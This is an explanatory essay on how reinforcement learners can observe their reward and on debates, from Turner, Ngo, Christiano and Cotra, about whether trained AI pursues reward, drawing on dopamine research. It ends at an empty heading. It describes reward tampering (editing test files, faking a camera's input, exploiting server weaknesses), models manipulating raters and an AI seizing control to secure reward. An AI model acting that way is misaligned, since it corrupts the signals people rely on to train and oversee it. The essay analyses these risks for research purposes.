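# Three Senses in Which a Reinforcement Learner Can "See" Its Reward

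## What it can mean for a learner to see its reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the program to make high-scoring behavior more frequent. The classic examples are mazes, board games and robots. Companies now also use it to improve large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants.

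When people say that a reinforcement learning program "sees" or "gets" its reward, they may mean it in any of three senses. The program may read the reward, or a record of earlier rewards, before it acts. The training procedure may use the reward to adjust the program without ever giving it the reward as an input. Or the program may read something else that tends to go along with the reward, such as the output of a software test. Researchers dispute whether trained systems come to pursue reward. A common argument is that humans are a poor guide to this question because they cannot observe or control their brains' reward signals, whereas AI systems can. An AI system may observe its reward in one of these senses but not another, so judging the argument requires knowing which sense it depends on.

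### The agent, its policy and its grader

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out the usual vocabulary in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook. An agent interacts with an environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each step the agent receives some representation of the environment's state and selects an action. One step later it receives a reward and a new state. If the interaction has a natural end, as in chess, one run from start to finish is called an episode. Engineers who train language models also call it a rollout or a trajectory.

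An agent's observation is what it receives at a given step, which may show only part of the state. A chess program observes the whole board, for example, while a robot observes only what its sensors pick up. The policy is the function that chooses an action based on what the agent has observed so far. In a language model, the policy is the network itself. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes the network as taking the current context and assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The observations are the text in that context: the task, the model's own earlier output, and the replies of any tools it has used. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

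The grader is the program, model or person whose judgment of an output produces the reward. For language models, *RL in the Wild* (2025) lists three common kinds of grader. The first is a set of fixed rules that check a response, for instance against a known answer. The second is a reward model, often a language model with extra training, which scores responses when nobody can write the rules down. The third is a stronger language model that engineers use as a judge.

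Sutton and Barto use "agent" for the learner and the decision maker together, so a reward that reaches the agent may have reached the part that learns, the part that decides, or both. Everyday descriptions of training are similarly ambiguous. The online essay *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* begins with a familiar story in which a human who approves of a model's actions "gives the model some reward", and then asks readers whether the story hides any assumptions. Technical writing can also be ambiguous. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report by the company RadixArk on its system for training language models, describes a coding environment in which the model "receives a final grade from a test suite". This could mean that the grade enters the text in front of the model or that it goes only to the program that trains it.

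The standard formal model assumes that the agent always observes its rewards, as *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out, but a small line of work drops this assumption. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives the example of an agent on a row of cells with a button that switches monitoring on and off. With monitoring off, the agent still receives the reward for reaching the last cell but does not observe it. Monitoring carries a penalty, so the best policy is to walk to the last cell with monitoring off. Yet the agent has to push the button at some point to learn this, because in this setting it cannot learn from a reward it does not observe. In language-model training, the training procedure often has every reward while the policy has none, so a description of what the agent observes has to treat the two separately.

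### Choosing actions and changing weights

Training alternates between two computations. Stanford CS 224R's lecture slides *Policy Gradients* show them as a loop of running the policy to collect a batch of data and then using the batch to improve the policy. In the first computation, the network produces actions while its weights stay fixed. In the second, a training algorithm uses the finished episodes and their rewards to work out how to change the weights, without having the network perform the task.

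In large systems these are separate programs, often on separate machines. Miles has one set of engines that generate attempts and a trainer that takes the completed attempts, computes the update and sends new weights back. In its fully asynchronous mode, the two run at the same time on different pools of processors, and the engines pause only to install new weights. *LlamaRL* (2025) describes another such system and gives an example with three components, in which the generator receives updated weights, the reward model receives the generated text, and the trainer receives the text with its scores. No channel in that example carries a score to the generator.

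The distinction concerns which data go into which computation, so it holds even when engineers run both programs alternately on the same processors. A number in the trainer's memory does not become an input to the policy just because the two share a chip.

### One bug and three ways to see the score

Suppose a coding agent (a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands) has to fix a bug in a small program. Eight tests check the fix. Three are in the project folder, where the agent can read and run them, and the other five are on a machine it cannot reach. The reward is 1 if all eight pass and 0 otherwise.

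In one possible attempt, the agent reads the bug report, opens a file, changes two lines and runs the tests it has. The terminal prints "3 passed". The agent declares the job done, which ends the episode. The grader then copies the repaired program to its own machine and runs all eight tests, using its own copies of the three visible ones. One hidden test fails, so the reward is 0.

Suppose the engineers now start a new attempt and add the line "reward on last attempt: 0" to the prompt. This is reward as input. The network reads this number before it acts, so the number can affect the next action as any other line of the prompt can, even without training. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, prompt a model repeatedly, each time including all of its earlier responses and their numerical scores. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) describes a similar arrangement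 in which the weights stay frozen and a fixed text template has one slot for the attempt and one for its reward.

Suppose instead that the engineers send the 0 to the training algorithm without adding it to the prompt. This is reward as training signal. After the episode ends, the algorithm uses the score, usually in comparison with the scores of other attempts, to make some actions more probable and others less so. The agent may behave differently on the next bug because its weights have changed, but the 0 never appears in any text it reads.

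The line "3 passed" is a reward correlate. The agent reads it during the episode and can act on it. It is connected to the reward because a program that fails a visible test cannot score 1. But it is distinct from the reward. In the attempt above, the terminal printed "3 passed" and the reward was 0.

Engineers build systems much like this example. Programming contests often split tests into public and private sets (*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, 2026), and in *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained models on contest problems with such a split. The model had up to three tries at each problem. If a try failed a public test, the next prompt showed the failing input with the expected and actual output, or else the error, and asked for another try. Once the public tests passed or the tries ran out, the episode ended and the private tests ran. The task reward was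 1 if every public and private test had passed, and −1 if any had failed. The policy had no access to the private tests, partly because a model given feedback on them could copy the expected outputs into its next answer.

Because passing the public tests ended the episode, the model never read a report of success during training. The correlate of reward that it saw was a list of errors. The scores themselves went into the training computation. For the smaller of the two models, this computation ran on 128 dedicated processors, and the model ran on another 160.

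### Three questions to put to any signal

It is easier to discuss what a system can see by asking three questions about a particular signal. Is the signal among the policy's inputs? Is it available before the decision that someone suspects it guides? Can the agent's actions change it? The answers for the bug-fixing agent follow.

| Signal | Among the policy's inputs? | There before the relevant decision? | Can the agent's actions change it? |
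|---|---|---|---|
| "Reward on last attempt: 0" in the prompt (reward as input) | Yes | Yes, before every action of the new attempt | No, the old attempt is over; the new attempt affects only what a later prompt will contain |
| The 1 or 0 for the present attempt, sent to the training algorithm (reward as training signal) | No | No, the grader computes it after the last action | Yes, by fixing the bug; the grader itself is out of reach |
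| "3 passed" in the terminal (reward correlate) | Yes, once the agent has run the tests | Yes, before the choice between more editing and stopping | Yes, by fixing the bug or by editing the test files |

A reward can belong to a step that comes before later decisions without appearing in the policy's inputs for those decisions. Gehring and colleagues also gave a penalty of 0.2 for any response that contained no valid code, including responses in the middle of an episode. The feedback templates have no place for this penalty, so the policy would read about the faulty code but not about the penalty.

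Whether a learner sees its reward in time to use it also depends on the decision. The line in the prompt gives an attempt's score only after that attempt is over, so the learner can't use it until the next attempt, when it is available from the start.

The answer to the question about control is almost always a trivial yes, because an agent can change its reward by doing the task better, as intended. Reward tampering, in which the agent changes the mechanism that produces the reward, is more worrying. Sutton and Barto exclude it by definition, by counting the computation of the reward as external to the agent wherever it physically happens. Their reason is that this computation defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily. They add that the agent may still know a good deal about how its rewards are produced. In a working system, someone has to enforce this limit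 on the agent's control. In the example, the grader uses its own copies of the tests, so an agent that rewrites the visible test files changes the printout but not the reward. If the grader ran the files from the project folder, the same edit could change both.

Training can also alter a grader without the agent acting to change it. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) compares a fixed external grader with a model that grades its own answers. With the fixed grader, the policy's reward can rise only if its outputs are ones that the grader already scores highly. When the same weights produce and grade the answers, an update can raise the measured reward by making the grading more lenient. The training algorithm makes this change between episodes, whereas an agent that edits a file makes the change through its own action. A yes-or-no answer to the question about control would not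 distinguish these cases.

### Several kinds of access at once

Engineers can combine these arrangements. A single training run could put the previous attempt's reward in the prompt, let the agent run the visible tests, and send the final 1 or 0 to the training algorithm. All three rows of the table would then describe the same system, and "the model sees its reward" would be true of the previous attempt's reward but not of the current one's.

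*Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) describes a real system in which the kinds of access are close to one another. On its two programming benchmarks, the public tests supply both the reward and the feedback that the policy reads. On one of them, the feedback includes the number of checks passed, so a policy with that count in its context has much the same information as the verifier that computes the reward. The private tests only measure the answers' true quality. On a set of mathematics problems, the feedback indicates only whether the previous answer was judged correct.

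If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the word "incorrect" in the prompt carries the same information as the line "reward on last attempt: 0", even though one is a word and the other a number. That makes the word hard to classify as a mere correlate of the reward. The same would be true of the bug-fixing agent's "3 passed" printout if its grader ran only the three visible tests, but the grader also runs five hidden tests, so the printout doesn't determine the reward.

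## The argument from human beings and the reply that AI systems differ

Human beings are a test case for the claim that learners come to pursue their reward. Part of human learning seems to work by reinforcement, in which the brain produces reward-like signals that change what a person does later. If people still end up wanting things other than these signals, AI systems might too. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, makes this argument in the online essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022).

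### Why most people would refuse to wirehead

Turner's main example is a person who goes for pizza with friends after work. The taste of the first bite releases reward in the brain. A process that Turner calls credit assignment then picks out the thoughts and decisions that led to the reward and makes them more likely in similar situations. These might include the thought that it would be fun to see friends, or that the pizza shop is close by. Since these thoughts are about friends and pizza, the person comes to seek friends and pizza, without needing to have any thought about reward.

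If someone instead sat down thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, credit assignment would strengthen that thought as well, and over many meals the person might come to care about reward for its own sake. Turner describes this as a path to wireheading, which for a person means activating the brain's reward system directly, without the food or company that normally activates it. He thinks most people's values form in other ways.

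He reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Someone who eats a lot of pizza gets a lot of reward, but they are a reward optimizer only if they would rather have the reward without the pizza than the pizza without the reward.

Some mathematical theorems seem to contradict this, because they guarantee that certain reinforcement learning algorithms end up with a policy that earns as much reward as possible. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table of how good each situation is and repeatedly passes the value of a situation back to the situations that lead to it. Turner points out that if people learned this way, and cocaine on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, its value would eventually reach a person's current situation and they would set off to get it. Real people aren't compelled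 to do this, because the theorems assume conditions that don't hold in real life. For example, they assume that the agent tries every action at least once, but an agent that did so in real life would soon die.

Many people know that drugs or electrodes would reward them, and still refuse. Turner argues that they refuse because they already care about other things. Someone who loves dogs can foresee that wireheading would turn them into a person who doesn't, so they decide against it. He expects that a robot that has learned to put away trash, and then finds out that a button controls its reward, would likewise not press it. Pressing the button would train the robot to press buttons, and it would put away less trash.

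The robot in this example knows about the button and can reach it, so lack of access doesn't explain its refusal. Access matters earlier, before the robot can foresee what the button would do to it. If it hit the button by accident then, the reward would make it hit the button again. Turner therefore advises keeping the button away from the robot until it can foresee these effects, and compares this to keeping cocaine out of a crib.

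He concedes that a few people strongly value reward for its own sake and many value it weakly, and he calls this the strongest remaining evidence that a trained AI system might do the same. In a footnote he considers a choice between pizza without pleasure and pleasure without pizza, and guesses that most people would take the pleasure unless they were very hungry. If pleasure were the same thing as reward, this would be a problem for his view, because most people would meet his definition of a reward optimizer, at least with respect to pizza. He doubts that they are the same but says he doesn't know how they are related. In the discussion under another essay, *Reward is not enough*, someone asks how a system like the human one avoids wireheading. The answer is "unreliably", since some people are hedonists and others are not.

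Turner has since narrowed his claim. In 2023 he added that the essay concerns model-free policy gradient methods, which do not plan with a model of the world. In 2025 he wrote that he had overlooked what language models learn before reinforcement learning begins. Because they have already been trained on a great deal of text, they may start reinforcement learning with thoughts about reward, which the training may then strengthen. Such a model resembles the diner who sits down thinking about how rewarding the pizza will be. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reports that signs of motivations resembling reward-seeking are starting to appear.

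### The disanalogy argument

The common reply to Turner is that people are a poor guide to AI systems. No one writer seems to have set this argument out in full, so the following is a reconstruction from its parts:

1. Reward signals in the brain shape what people want, but most people do not pursue the signals themselves.
2. People cannot observe these signals or control them directly.
3. People fail to pursue the signals because they cannot observe or control them.
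4. AI systems trained by reinforcement learning can observe their reward and can control it, or will be able to once they are capable enough.
5. Therefore, the human case gives no reason to expect that AI systems will not pursue their reward.

*Reward Is Not Enough* comes closest to stating the second premise. It describes the brainstem and hypothalamus, the parts of the brain that calculate reward, as "more-or-less locked down", meaning that they do not seem to learn. If they learned to maximize a signal they calculate, the resulting behavior would hardly help an animal survive. Other brain areas that help with the calculation seem to have their own training signals, and the essay says that people cannot directly and intentionally control some of these systems. These points all concern control, and a person might still be able to observe a signal they cannot control.

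The fullest case for the fourth premise is a thought experiment from Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. A popular account of it appears in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and a camera shows this number to an agent that learns to maximize it. The agent's past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. A sufficiently advanced agent would want to know which of the two matters, and it could find out by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward would then match the paper, and from then on it would try to control what the camera sees. The researchers argue that, under a handful of assumptions they find plausible,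 any reinforcement learning agent that can intervene in its own feedback will do the same.

Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, describes a different kind of control in her appendices to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. The reward for her imagined AI system comes from operations on the developer's servers, which are likely to have security weaknesses. A system that exploited a weakness could control its reward without reading it. The magic-box agent, by contrast, reads its reward through the camera before it learns to control it. The fourth premise covers both kinds of access.

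The third premise is a causal claim, and the argument fails without it. People might lack access to their reward signals but have a different reason for not pursuing them. Turner's proposed reason is that people can foresee what wireheading would do to the things they care about. A contributor to the forum discussion *AGI and Wireheading* says he would refuse to wirehead even if he had fine control over the connections in his own brain. This is one person's guess about a situation he has never been in, but anyone who holds the third premise has to explain why he is wrong or unusual.

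### Ngo and Christiano on a goal that the policy does not observe

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected both to Cohen and colleagues' paper and to the takeover scenario that Cotra's appendices accompany. In the scenario, a company trains a model on human ratings of its work. The model learns to do whatever earns high ratings, which sometimes means manipulating the raters. Once it is powerful enough, its best way to secure high reward is to seize control from humans. Cotra adds that a model with other motives would have much the same reason to take over. Ngo complained that Cotra concentrated on the case in which the model wants reward.

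Ngo thought reward would be a hard goal to learn. During an episode, a policy makes decisions using a rich stream of text or video that does not include the reward. Goals about things the policy observes should be easier to learn, just as it is easier to learn to care about children than about genes. He added that people hardly care how their reward centers connect to the rest of the brain. If they want to influence those centers at all, it is for the sake of pleasure and pain, which they observe directly. With enough training, a policy might still come to pursue reward, but Ngo guessed that by then AI systems would already be superhuman and would have either killed everyone or solved AI alignment.

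Ngo agrees with the disanalogy argument that what a learner can observe affects which goals it acquires. But he thinks AI policies are like people in this respect, so he would reject the fourth premise as it applies to observation.

Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, replied that Ngo's points might count against the claim that AI will certainly seize power to get reward, but hardly against a 50% chance that it will. He thought genes were a poor comparison because models will understand the idea of reward during training, whereas people did not understand genes while evolution was shaping them. He suggested comparing the wish to have children during one's life with the wish to leave a legacy after death. People have both wishes, although nobody observes their own legacy. He saw no reason to think a goal is less natural because the learner never observes whether the goal has been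 met.

Christiano also gave a positive reason to expect models to care about reward. Doing a task leads people to believe that the model did it, which leads to a high reward and then to the update. Human evaluators make mistakes, so some training examples will reward a model for seeming to have done the task. A model that cares only about the task will earn less on these examples than one that cares about the evaluation. This argument requires training to find the higher-scoring policy, but it doesn't require the policy to read its reward. Christiano thought there was a roughly even chance that training would find such a policy before AI can take over alignment research.

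He gave the human evidence little weight because he doubted that human learning is only reinforcement from a reward circuit. Commenting on Turner's essay, he said that the details of people's fear of death and their wish for their children to succeed did not seem to fit that theory. Turner answered that he had never claimed people were purely reinforcement learners. Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, questioned what "purely" could mean, since programmers call a whole program a reinforcement learning agent even though it may include much else, such as a world model that learns by prediction. Byrnes would still have softened Turner's conclusion from saying that an agent won't try to maximize reward to saying that it won't necessarily do so.

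Ngo later explained that he had been arguing only against the outcome in which a policy values reward for its own sake and pursues it over the long term. He found it plausible that a policy would want reward for its own sake within the current episode, or that it would pursue reward as a means to some other long-term goal. In either case, the policy would be pursuing something it does not observe. The remaining disagreement is therefore about which goals come first and how far into the future they extend.

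### Brain reward and genetic fitness

Ngo uses different comparisons in his remarks about reward centers and genes. The first treats a person's brain as the thing being trained, while the second treats evolution as the training process and people as its product.

| | Brain-reward comparison | Evolution comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpart of reward | Signals in the brain | Inclusive genetic fitness: roughly, success in passing on one's genes, including through relatives |
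| Counterpart of the training algorithm | Learning within one brain | Natural selection |
| What changes | What the same person does later | Which genes are common in later generations |

These two counterparts of reward can diverge. Sex with contraception, for example, may produce plenty of brain reward but no gain in fitness. Brian Tomasik makes a related distinction. He says that people carry out the adaptations evolution gave them rather than trying to maximize fitness, while their reward functions depend on concrete things such as their own happiness.

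Turner uses both comparisons, for different purposes. The pizza example concerns brain reward. He uses evolution to answer the argument that selecting AI systems for high reward must produce systems that want reward. He replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who do not aim at it. This counterexample shows that the inference isn't valid in general, but the conclusion could still be true of AI systems.

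Objections to the evolution comparison usually don't concern access to reward signals. Joe Carlsmith points out that natural selection could not have aimed people's motives at genetic fitness, because until recently people had no such concept. AI systems, however, acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in their development. In the Hear This Idea episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says that evolution is slow and learns only from events that happen. For example, it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world could test a policy on imagined sperm banks in advance. Both objections could be correct even if people had complete access to their brains' reward signals, so neither supports the claim that people ignore those signals because they lack access to them.

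The evolution comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. A contributor to *When is reward ever the optimization target* notes that evolution is often cited as a process that cannot plan or model its environment, yet it produced people who do both. Simple policy gradient training could likewise produce a network that plans in order to get reward. But the precedent is only partial, because people rarely make plans to maximize their genetic fitness.

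Christiano argued that evolution weakens the evidence from brain reward. Evolution favored people who pursued things in the outside world, and it could tune the brain's reinforcement learning and add other mechanisms to make them do so. So people might care about the outside world even if reinforcement learners usually want reward. If *p* is the probability that they would in that case, then finding that people do care about the outside world multiplies the odds against the view that reinforcement learners usually want reward by at most 1/*p*, which is 1.25 when *p* is 0.8. (Christiano's comment assigns the 80% to the opposite hypothesis, but the limit he gives follows only if the 80% is *p*.) He thought the real effect was smaller and would move his odds about trained neural networks by less than 10%.

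Another participant put *p* at about 0.2, which would allow a factor of up to 5. This participant reasoned that evolution could have produced people who wanted only the good feeling of eating or of seeing a child born, since they would still have to eat and have children to get it. When someone asked whether such a person would sacrifice themselves for their children, the participant thought probably not, and conceded perhaps one bit of evidence, a factor of 2. Nobody knows how to measure *p*, so these figures mainly show how much of the disagreement about human evidence depends on it.

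### Observing, having access and understanding

The participants also use the same words for different things. When Ngo says that policies do not observe reward, he means reward as input. Christiano replied that training data are the only thing AI systems observe, and that reward looks like one more kind of data. His sense of "observe" includes reward as training signal, which the system as a whole observes even though the policy does not observe it in Ngo's sense.

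Cotra preferred the word "access". She said that the model seemed to her to have more or less direct access to reward, and that she could easily imagine an AI system asking how much reward an episode would get if the developers used it for training. A system needs a concept of reward to ask that question, but it doesn't need to have read a reward value. Another participant asked when the model would have this access, since the reward for a decision usually comes only afterwards. This participant argued that the model is more likely to learn to want a finish line or a pile of gold coins, because these are already in view.

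Christiano uses "understand" to mean having the concept. *Demand characteristics*, an essay on reward-seeking in language models, says that these models already know about human feedback and reward models before reinforcement learning begins, and can reason about what an evaluation is testing for. Similarly, a person can learn from a textbook that the brain has reward signals without ever detecting one.

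Ngo remarks that people directly observe pleasure and pain. This is a further sense of "observe", since people feel pleasure and pain rather than reading them as numbers. Whether feeling pleasure counts as observing a reward signal depends on how the two are related in the brain.

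## What people can observe and control of the brain's reward signals

The best-studied candidate for a reward signal in the brain is dopamine, a chemical that certain midbrain neurons release into regions involved in motivation and choice. The evidence suggests that dopamine does something other than produce pleasure, although popular writing treats it as the pleasure chemical. If popular writing were right, people would observe their reward signal whenever they enjoyed something, and the second premise of the disanalogy argument would be false.

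### Dopamine as a prediction error

In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) set out to explain recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a small light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, the burst came when the light came on, and the juice no longer produced one. If the monkey then made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired below their normal rate just when the juice should have come.

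If the neurons simply signaled juice, they would have kept firing when it arrived. Schultz and colleagues proposed that they signal an error in prediction, like the one in a learning algorithm called temporal difference learning. The algorithm keeps a running prediction of the reward still to come. At each step it computes:

error = reward now + prediction after this step − prediction before it

The full formula also shrinks the later prediction slightly, so distant rewards count for less. A positive error raises the earlier prediction, and a negative error lowers it.

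Suppose the juice is worth 1 and comes one step after the light, and each error at the time of the juice moves the prediction made at the light by half the error. Nothing predicts the light, so the prediction before it stays at 0.

| Trial | Prediction once the light is on | Error at the light | Error when juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Second | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Third | 0.75 | +0.75 | +0.25 |
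| After many trials | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| After many trials, no juice | 1 | +1 | −1 |

The first row and the last two match the recordings. A trained monkey gets as much juice as before, but its neurons don't respond to it because it is no better than expected. Someone who could perceive this signal would learn how things compared with their expectations rather than how good things were. They also wouldn't learn what the good thing was, since the neurons responded in much the same way to juice and to a small piece of apple.

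The formula also includes the "reward now" term, so the brain must have some measure of reward apart from the error. According to the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026), it is still unclear how the brain arrives at this value. "The brain's reward signal" in the disanalogy argument is therefore ambiguous, since it could mean either this value or the dopamine error.

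Prediction errors also explain an effect called blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and the light then appears together with a sound before the same food, the rat learns nothing about the sound because the light already predicts the food and there is no error to learn from. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes an experiment in which artificially activating rats' dopamine neurons was enough to restore learning about the added cue. This is stronger evidence than recordings alone, because the researchers caused the signal themselves.

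### What later experiments changed

Dudhabhate and Costa describe the resemblance between dopamine signals and prediction errors as probably one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. In the original recordings, though, 55 to 80% of dopamine neurons showed this resemblance, and later work found that neurons projecting to different regions behave differently. In 2013, researchers found that dopamine in one region rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although the simple theory predicts no response. A small change to how the model assigns value to nearby rewards can account for this rise.

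*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) presents a more serious challenge. The researchers trained thirsty mice to associate a tone with sugar water, leaving either one minute or ten minutes between trials. Standard models imply that more pairings in an hour should produce more learning, but the mice with ten-minute gaps learned after 8.8 pairings on average, compared with 94 for those with one-minute gaps. Both groups therefore needed about the same total time. The researchers propose instead that each reward triggers learning about which cues came before it.

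Some evidence supports the older theory. The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* describes an experiment that suddenly moved mice closer to or farther from a reward in virtual reality. Dopamine briefly rose after forward jumps and fell after backward ones, as expected if it tracks changes in predicted reward. A commentary, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), argues that other recent results also support the theory, once researchers account for what an animal believes about its task.

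Mesa also reports a result that has so far appeared only as a preprint. Naoshige Uchida's team at Harvard trained mice by following an odor with direct stimulation of dopamine-releasing fibers instead of water. Neurons that normally come to respond to reward-predicting odors also came to respond to this one, so the stimulation could substitute for a natural reward, at least in this circuit. Costa, who was not involved, noted that the team had measured facial expressions and that a change in the animals' choices would be more convincing.

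These disputes are about what dopamine teaches and when. None of the competing theories implies that a person can perceive the signal.

### Wanting and liking

The University of Michigan's *The Good Rush* traces the idea that dopamine produces pleasure to early experiments in which the dopamine system became active when animals encountered a reward. But this activity could also reflect the animal learning about the reward or being drawn to it. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at Michigan, distinguishes "liking", the pleasure of having something, from "wanting", the pull that makes an animal pursue it.

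Animals can show signs of pleasure even when their dopamine is disrupted. Moran (2026), in *When scientists disrupted dopamine in hungry rats, the animals still showed pleasure*, describes rats that stopped working for food after researchers disrupted their dopamine, but still seemed to enjoy sweet food placed in their mouths. Researchers judge this enjoyment from facial reactions, such as licking the lips, so the evidence is indirect. Nora Volkow, who has long studied dopamine and addiction, also objects in Scientific American's *Dopamine* to the media's portrayal of dopamine as a simple pleasure molecule.

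Felt pleasure is therefore distinct from the dopamine teaching signal. "Wanting" is distinct from both, because it affects what an animal does now, whereas a teaching signal affects what it will do later. Dopamine seems to be involved in both wanting and learning. Schultz and colleagues had already given it two roles, changing connections between neurons and influencing the choice of action.

### The three senses applied to a person

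In people, dopamine release is the closest match to reward as a training signal. It helps change connections in the brain, and people can't perceive it as dopamine or tell how large the last burst was. The match is imperfect because dopamine also influences current choices. For example, it can make food more attractive to someone who doesn't know dopamine is involved.

Pleasure is closer to reward as input. A person can use the feeling to decide whether to take another bite, and can remember it when choosing a restaurant a month later. A treat can be enjoyable even when fully expected, so pleasure doesn't directly measure the prediction error. It might reflect the "reward now" term, but probably not exactly. Steven Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, thinks pleasure has a complicated relationship with the reward signal.

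Food, money, praise and grades are reward correlates. People can see them and plan to get more of them, but the reward they bring varies. In Byrnes's example, a salty cracker is more rewarding to people when they are low on salt, because the hypothalamus and brainstem get information about salt levels directly from the body. He thinks even the idea of eating the cracker can then trigger reward, which would give people some indirect influence over the signal through what they think about.

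The second premise, that people cannot observe their reward signals or control them directly, is therefore roughly right about dopamine in everyday life. It is much weaker if feeling pleasure counts as observing reward, and some animals and people have had direct control of their reward signals.

### Electrodes

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and gave each rat a lever that switched on a brief current. Rats with electrodes in certain regions pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour, and largely stopped once the experimenters turned off the current. Later work found that pathways associated with dopamine neurons were among the most effective places to stimulate. Schultz and colleagues note that rats often choose the stimulation over food and sex.

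A rat that prefers the current to food looks like a reward optimizer by Turner's definition. But it learned to press the lever by pressing it and getting the current. It did not need to know that it had a reward signal, and the pressing does not prove that it felt pleasure.

A few people have been able to stimulate their own brains. In 1972, Charles Moan and Robert Heath described a 24-year-old man whom they had allowed to do this as part of an attempt to change his homosexuality. In one three-hour session he pressed the button about 1,500 times, and he protested when they disconnected him. In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. The current also produced erotic sensations, and she came to use it all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. She developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust the dial. At times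 she asked her family to limit her access to the device, and later demanded it back.

Doctors tend to publish cases because they are striking, so we cannot infer from these two how most people would behave with an electrode. Both patients had a control and felt its effects, but had no display of the brain's reward signal, so their cases do show that control can be enough to produce compulsive use in some people. The woman's requests to limit her access suggest that she still cared about other things. Berridge has questioned whether such stimulation always produces great pleasure or sometimes produces mainly an urge to press again.

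### Addictive drugs

Drugs give many more people a cruder form of control. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong dopamine's effect on the neurons that receive it. One theory of addiction, which Dudhabhate and Costa mention as disputed, is that drugs keep producing prediction errors however well the user predicts their effects. In the juice example, the error disappears once the prediction reaches 1. Suppose a drug always produced an error of at least 0.5. With the same learning rate, the prediction would rise by at least 0.25 with every dose. The user would want the drug more and more, without necessarily enjoying it more.

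Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine is also critical for learning about events that involve no reward. They suggest that drugs could distort this learning too. If so, addiction would not be purely a case of an animal pursuing its reward signal.

Most people who try an addictive drug do not become dependent on it. James Anthony and colleagues estimated from an American survey in the early 1990s that about 17% of people who had ever used cocaine had become dependent. Brief access to direct control of reward evidently does not make everyone pursue it. But this doesn't show that people generally resist such control, since many of those who did not become dependent took little of the drug, could not easily get more, or feared the consequences.

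### Watching the dopamine midbrain on a screen

Drugs and electrodes let people control the brain's reward signals without a readout, which neurofeedback provides. James Sulzer and colleagues (2013) had people lie in a brain scanner and imagine rewarding scenes while a display tracked activity in the dopamine midbrain. The display rose with the activity for 15 participants and moved in the opposite direction for 17. Both groups could raise the activity before they had any feedback, but only accurate feedback improved this ability.

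Jeff MacInnes and colleagues (2016) found that untrained people's efforts to motivate themselves did not reliably activate part of this region. After training with a display of its activity, participants could raise that activity without the display, while groups that received false feedback or none could not. The two studies' results differ on how much control people have without training, but both suggest that a readout helps them gain some.

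These experiments show little about whether people want the signal. Participants raised the activity because the researchers asked them to, and the researchers did not test whether they would give up food or money to keep doing it. The scanner also measures changes in blood oxygen across a small region that contains neurons other than dopamine neurons, so the displayed signal at best correlates with dopamine release.

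### Why knowing about the signal may not create a desire for it

To explain why people can know about electrodes and drugs without wanting them, Byrnes pictures the brain as an agent with desires, plus a little demon that edits those desires. The agent has a model of the world and makes plans. The demon, which stands for a simple learning rule, understands nothing about the world. It compares the reward signal with how much the agent desired what happened, and if they differ, it adjusts the desirability of whatever the agent is thinking about.

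As in Turner's pizza example, thoughts about reward itself can get credit, but so can thoughts of food and friends. Byrnes therefore expects people to have only a weak drive to wirehead, meaning they would like more reward, other things being equal.

Byrnes gives three reasons why the drive might be weak or absent. The first is a version of blocking he calls "finders keepers". A child learns that eating candy predicts a certain reward, and years later learns that certain neural signals predict it too. Because the candy already predicts the reward, there is no prediction error left to make the thought of the neural signals appealing. Second, credit may go mainly to things that slightly precede the error, in which case the reward signal itself comes too late. Third, learning may favor simple sensory cues over abstract ideas, though Byrnes says he is still confused about how this works.

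The account can explain both refusal and addiction. Reading about cocaine doesn't deliver the reward that cocaine does, so a reader can know that the drug would feel intense without craving it. Taking the drug produces a large prediction error, and craving can follow. The account is weakest where it extends results from animals to adult humans. Blocking experiments typically use cues such as lights and sounds, and it's a guess that the same process keeps people from wanting something as abstract as a signal in their own brains.

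If Byrnes is right, the third premise is at best incomplete. People who learn about their reward signals still don't pursue them, mainly because they already want the things that predicted reward earlier. Access could still have mattered earlier, since a child who could perceive the signal from birth, just before each reward, might have come to want the signal before wanting candy.

### Is the brain a reinforcement learner?

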